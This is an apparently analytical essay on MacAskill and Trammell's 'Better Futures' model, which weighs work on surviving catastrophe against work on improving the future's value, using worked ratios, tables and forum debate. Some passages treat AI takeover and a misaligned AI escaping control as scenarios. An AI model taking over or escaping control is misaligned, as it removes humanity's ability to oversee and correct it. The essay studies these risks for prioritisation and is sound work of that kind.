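MacAskill and Trammell measure how much there is to gain from each kind of work in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the essay series *Better Futures*. Their model has two factors:

**value of the future = S × F**

S, for surviving, is the probability that nothing locks humanity into a future of almost no value by 2100. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. Here "the best feasible future" means one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

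Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which MacAskill says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Raising F to 100% instead would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating every existential risk this century.

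The ratio between the two gains is:

**ratio = S / (1 − S) × (1 − F) / F**

With S at 80% and F at 10%, this is 4 × 9, or 36. Other views give very different answers:

| S | F | Gain from removing all catastrophe risk | Gain from removing all shortfall in F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
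| 20% | 10% | 8 | 18 | 2.25 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 0.44 |

If S is 20%, there is still more to gain from improving F than from raising S, but only about twice as much. Compared with an S of 80%, preventing catastrophe is four times as valuable because there is four times as much risk to remove, and a better future is worth a quarter as much because humanity is less likely to reach it. Improving F offers the larger gain whenever S is higher than F, so flourishing can be the larger problem even if survival is unlikely, as long as F is lower still.

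One reason to think F is as low as 10% is that a future's value may be the product of how well it does on many separate dimensions, such as who has rights and how people use distant resources. A future that scored 60% on each of five dimensions would then be worth only 8% of the best one. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) compares today's rich countries to Cockaigne, the medieval land of plenty. A medieval peasant might have considered these countries perfect, but people who live in them can see how much is still wrong.

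A future with a low F could still be good. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, points out in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be wildly better than the present. A reader who thinks such a future would be close to the best feasible one would use a high F, as in the table's last row, where there is more to gain from preventing catastrophe.

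The ratio of 36 also depends on treating a 1% cut in the risk of catastrophe and a 1% cut in the shortfall as equal progress. The first lowers the risk from 20% to 19.8%. The second raises F from 10% to 10.9%, making surviving futures 9% more valuable on average, and the model gives no reason to think that the two cuts are equally easy. By definition, humanity has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a future at least as good as the best feasible one, so most of the 72 points may be out of reach.

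Christiano's 2019 figure of 1/20,000 gives a more practical test. If his 10% risk were the only one, someone else could match that gain by making surviving futures about 1/18,000 better. This threshold is the same whether F is 1% or 50%. A low F means there is more room for improvement, but nobody has an estimate like Christiano's for how much one person could improve those futures.

The two kinds of work also make each other more valuable. Eliminating a 20% risk gains two percentage points if F is 10%, and ten if F is 50%.

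### Which worlds need saving

MacAskill and Trammell give another reason to think preventing catastrophe is worth less than it seems. We can avert a catastrophe only in a world that was heading for one, and such a world is probably badly run in other ways.

In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%. A badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and F is 10%, as before.

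Now suppose someone averts a catastrophe. The chance that it was heading for a badly run world is:

**(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 95%**

The expected F in the rescued world is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Removing all the risk gains 0.38 percentage points instead of two, and the ratio between the two kinds of work rises from 36 to about 185. If badly run worlds also tend to produce enormous suffering, saving them could do harm.

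This resembles the earlier argument about fragile and robust worlds. But the result depends on risk being higher where government is bad, and risk could instead be lower there.

Forethought's *Supplement* includes a counterexample to its own argument. Nobody knows how much capability developers can eventually get from a given amount of computing. If they can get a great deal, AI may become dangerous more suddenly, which makes a takeover more likely. But the same efficiency would let a surviving civilisation create more value with its resources. If the riskier world in the example were the one with an F of 19%, the expected F after a rescue would be 18.1%, and preventing catastrophe would be worth almost twice as much as it first appeared. MacAskill and Trammell think their original argument is stronger, but they call the matter debatable.

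One reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* pointed to competition between companies and between countries, which has driven much of human progress and also drives the risk from AI. A world with a single all-powerful government might be safer but worse to live in. MacAskill replied that competition's past success is a poor guide to what follows AGI, because science and economic growth would no longer distinguish good societies from bad ones. He is torn about centralisation.

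Another reader said that their p(doom) depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which has little to do with how well people run the world. MacAskill answered that the relevant worlds are those where an extra effort prevented catastrophe and nobody else had already made that effort, whereas in a well-run world somebody probably would have. His argument is reasonable for an easy precaution that everyone neglected, but weaker for a problem so hard that even a competent society needs every researcher it can get.

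The fivefold reduction is therefore best treated as an illustration. Christiano's point about incompetent societies gives some support for a positive link between risk and bad government, but not for one this strong.

### What could become permanent

Maxipok could be right even without Dichotomy if only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. Wars and dictatorships, for example, might matter enormously to the people who live through them but make no difference a million years later.

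MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument supports less than it seems to. If the effects of everything short of the end of civilisation eventually fade, so would the effects of an AI takeover that left a machine civilisation behind. We should then aim to prevent the end of civilisation, whoever runs it, and most alignment work would lose its longtermist justification. Someone who thinks an AI takeover would do permanent damage already accepts that values and power can be locked in.

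They think such a lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. One mechanism is an AI-enforced institution of the kind that could also provide lasting safety, and another is the settlement of space. The distances between stars may make a settled star system easy to defend, even against a much stronger attacker. If so, whoever first claims a system could keep it indefinitely, and the first division of space would determine what happens there.

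The original cause of a lock-in need not be permanent. A dictator might hold power for ten years and use them to secure twenty more. If AGI arrived in that time, the dictator could use it to make the regime last forever.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several ways to influence such events:

- Governments could put expiry dates on treaties about space and digital minds, so that later generations have to renew them.
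- They could ban claims to resources in space until people have had time to decide how to divide them.
- Campaigners could try to prevent any single company or country from controlling AGI.
- People could use AI to examine moral questions before making decisions that nobody can reverse.

Small changes in who controls resources might be important. Suppose value is proportional to resources, one group would use them almost perfectly, and the rest would waste them. Shifting 1% of all resources to the first group raises F by one point. With S at 80%, that is worth 0.8 points, or two-fifths of the gain from eliminating all risk of catastrophe. But every group will think it is the one that would use the resources well, so this reasoning could also encourage a scramble for power.

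MacAskill tries to avoid that by aiming for what he calls viatopia, a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future without deciding in advance what it looks like. In such a society, the risk of catastrophe would be very low, and people with different moral views could thrive and would make major decisions after careful reflection. But rival governments that would agree not to destroy the world might still refuse to pursue viatopia. Maxipok has a practical advantage here because it requires no shared view of what comes after survival.

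MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to broaden their aim from existential risks to "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the future's expected value by at least a thousandth. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* makes clear that they do not think preventing catastrophe has become less valuable in absolute terms.

### Whether anyone can improve the future on purpose

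Scale is only one of the three factors usually used to compare problems. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. Hardly anyone today cares whether people thousands of years from now make a subtle moral mistake, but most people badly want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, so governments may spend far more on prevention once the danger is obvious.

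They also guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancels its advantage in neglectedness. They put its advantage in scale at around 100, so by their figures, work on flourishing does about a hundred times as much good for the same effort. Yet they conclude only that flourishing is at least comparable in priority to preventing catastrophe. MacAskill says that doubts about tractability stop him from ranking it higher. That caution is sensible, because a product of rough guesses needs a large correction, and they trust the tractability figure least.

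For someone who puts S at 20% and F at 10%, flourishing has only 2.25 times the scale of preventing catastrophe. If flourishing is ten times more neglected but a hundred times less tractable, work on preventing catastrophe is more than four times as valuable. At the opposite ends of both ranges, work on flourishing is more than twenty times as valuable.

One reason to expect slow progress is that rules on the rights of digital minds or the ownership of stars need agreement between many governments, whereas one company can pay for alignment research by itself. People may also resist giving AI systems rights that would limit their use. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader doubted that space treaties would survive once a great power had a decisive advantage. Moorhouse agreed that nobody should expect binding treaties to hold, though there may be other ways to influence what happens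 in space. Moorhouse also did not think the subject should be the next big cause.

MacAskill and Trammell's best reply is the history of AI safety. They were very sceptical about it in its early days, when almost no organisations worked on AI takeover, and they now think they were wrong. Researchers made the problem more tractable by studying it. Work on flourishing could begin in the same way, with smaller versions of later questions, such as who owns the minerals in an asteroid.

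In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill lists many possible projects and expects a good number to turn out misguided or even harmful. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that many may have no effect, but argues that they should help on average if this century has permanent consequences. That is plausible for projects that postpone irreversible decisions, but less so for projects that promote particular values, because a mistake about those values could also become permanent.

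### If there is little time left

The field of AI safety took many years to build. In August 2025, MacAskill and Trammell accepted that superintelligence might arrive before a new field could achieve much, and said that work on the most neglected parts of flourishing looked better if AGI was at least three years away. They also advised many people to build up skills or savings first, but there will be no time for that if superintelligence arrives within a year, as Christiano now thinks it might.

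Short timelines make it urgent to decide what values to give the first very capable AI systems and who will control them. Questions about distant galaxies can probably wait until AI systems are able to help with them.

*Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) describes a week-long discussion of the essays, which Tremlett organised on the EA Forum in April. A long exchange was about whether to pause AI development immediately. One participant argued that every month of progress closes off opportunities to improve the future, and that a pause would give people time to make AI better at moral reasoning. Another preferred to wait two years, because they thought a pause would be perhaps ten times more useful once AI could help with that work.

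The first participant replied that an early pause could make a later one easier. They also worried that AI might become good at mathematics and persuasion well before philosophy, because researchers can check a proof but have no quick test of moral wisdom. Such a system might convince people of bad ideas faster than it helped them find good ones. If that is right, waiting for AI's help is a poor way to answer the questions that most affect F.

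### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

MacAskill and Assadi attack a version of maxipok that says that, in the most important decisions, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at preventing catastrophe. Bostrom's rule of thumb requires much less, because a rule of thumb doesn't have to be right every time. A few cases like the world government can refute the strong claim without showing that people would do better by abandoning the rule of thumb.

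A weaker form of Dichotomy might be enough to defend maxipok. Perhaps most lock-ins that move humanity away from the best futures would destroy more than nine-tenths of the possible value. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. A permanent dictatorship is an obvious candidate. Both sides would want to prevent it, so the dispute is then partly about labels.

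In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader worried that aiming for a near-perfect future means risking everything on a long shot, when people could steadily improve the future they are likely to get. Suppose one policy guarantees a future worth 10% of the best possible one, and another gives a 5% chance of the best and a 95% chance of a future worth nothing. The second policy is more likely to produce a great future but has half the expected value. Moorhouse replied that maxipok and aiming for great futures are both ways of approximating expected value, so neither justifies choosing the second policy. If that policy had a 12% chance of success, it would have the higher expected value, but Moorhouse would still allow that it might be the wrong choice. Moorhouse hopes the two approaches will recommend similar things in practice, such as preventing a small group from seizing power.

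### Alignment and both factors

Preventing catastrophe and improving the future may both require alignment. If a misaligned AI takes control and wants nothing of value, earlier agreements about space and the rights of digital minds will be useless. One commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argued that survival and flourishing both depend mainly on alignment, and that solving it would probably lead to a near-optimal future because few people would deliberately prevent others from flourishing forever.

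The second half of that is doubtful, because the users of an aligned AI might be selfish, mistaken or in competition with one another. But the first half is a strong reason to prioritise alignment for anyone who thinks a takeover is likely and would leave a worthless future. In the model, no improvement in F can make up for an S close to zero.

The boundary between the factors is also less clear than it looks in the formula. MacAskill acknowledges that some AI takeovers count as failures of survival, while others that leave a future of some value only lower F. Choosing good values for an AI can therefore raise F even if the AI later escapes control. Preventing futures full of suffering also counts as work on F, although many people would think of it as preventing a catastrophe.

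Much AI work affects both factors, so its side effects can matter as much as its main purpose. If a project raises S from 80% to 81% and F stays at 10%, the product of the two rises by 0.1 percentage points. If the project also raises F to 10.1%, perhaps by helping people to check an AI's moral reasoning, the gain is 0.18 points. But if the project lowers F to 9.88% by making AI more obedient in a way that helps a would-be dictator, almost all of the gain disappears.

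The ratio of 36 is largely irrelevant to people who count only those alive today, because most of the shortfall in F concerns a distant future that no one alive today will see. Preventing a catastrophe protects the lives of people alive today directly. People who hold this view still have reason to care about who controls advanced AI, since a dictatorship could begin within their lifetimes. Moorhouse says longtermism rarely determines which subjects seem worth studying at Forethought, because most of them could matter enormously within a few decades.
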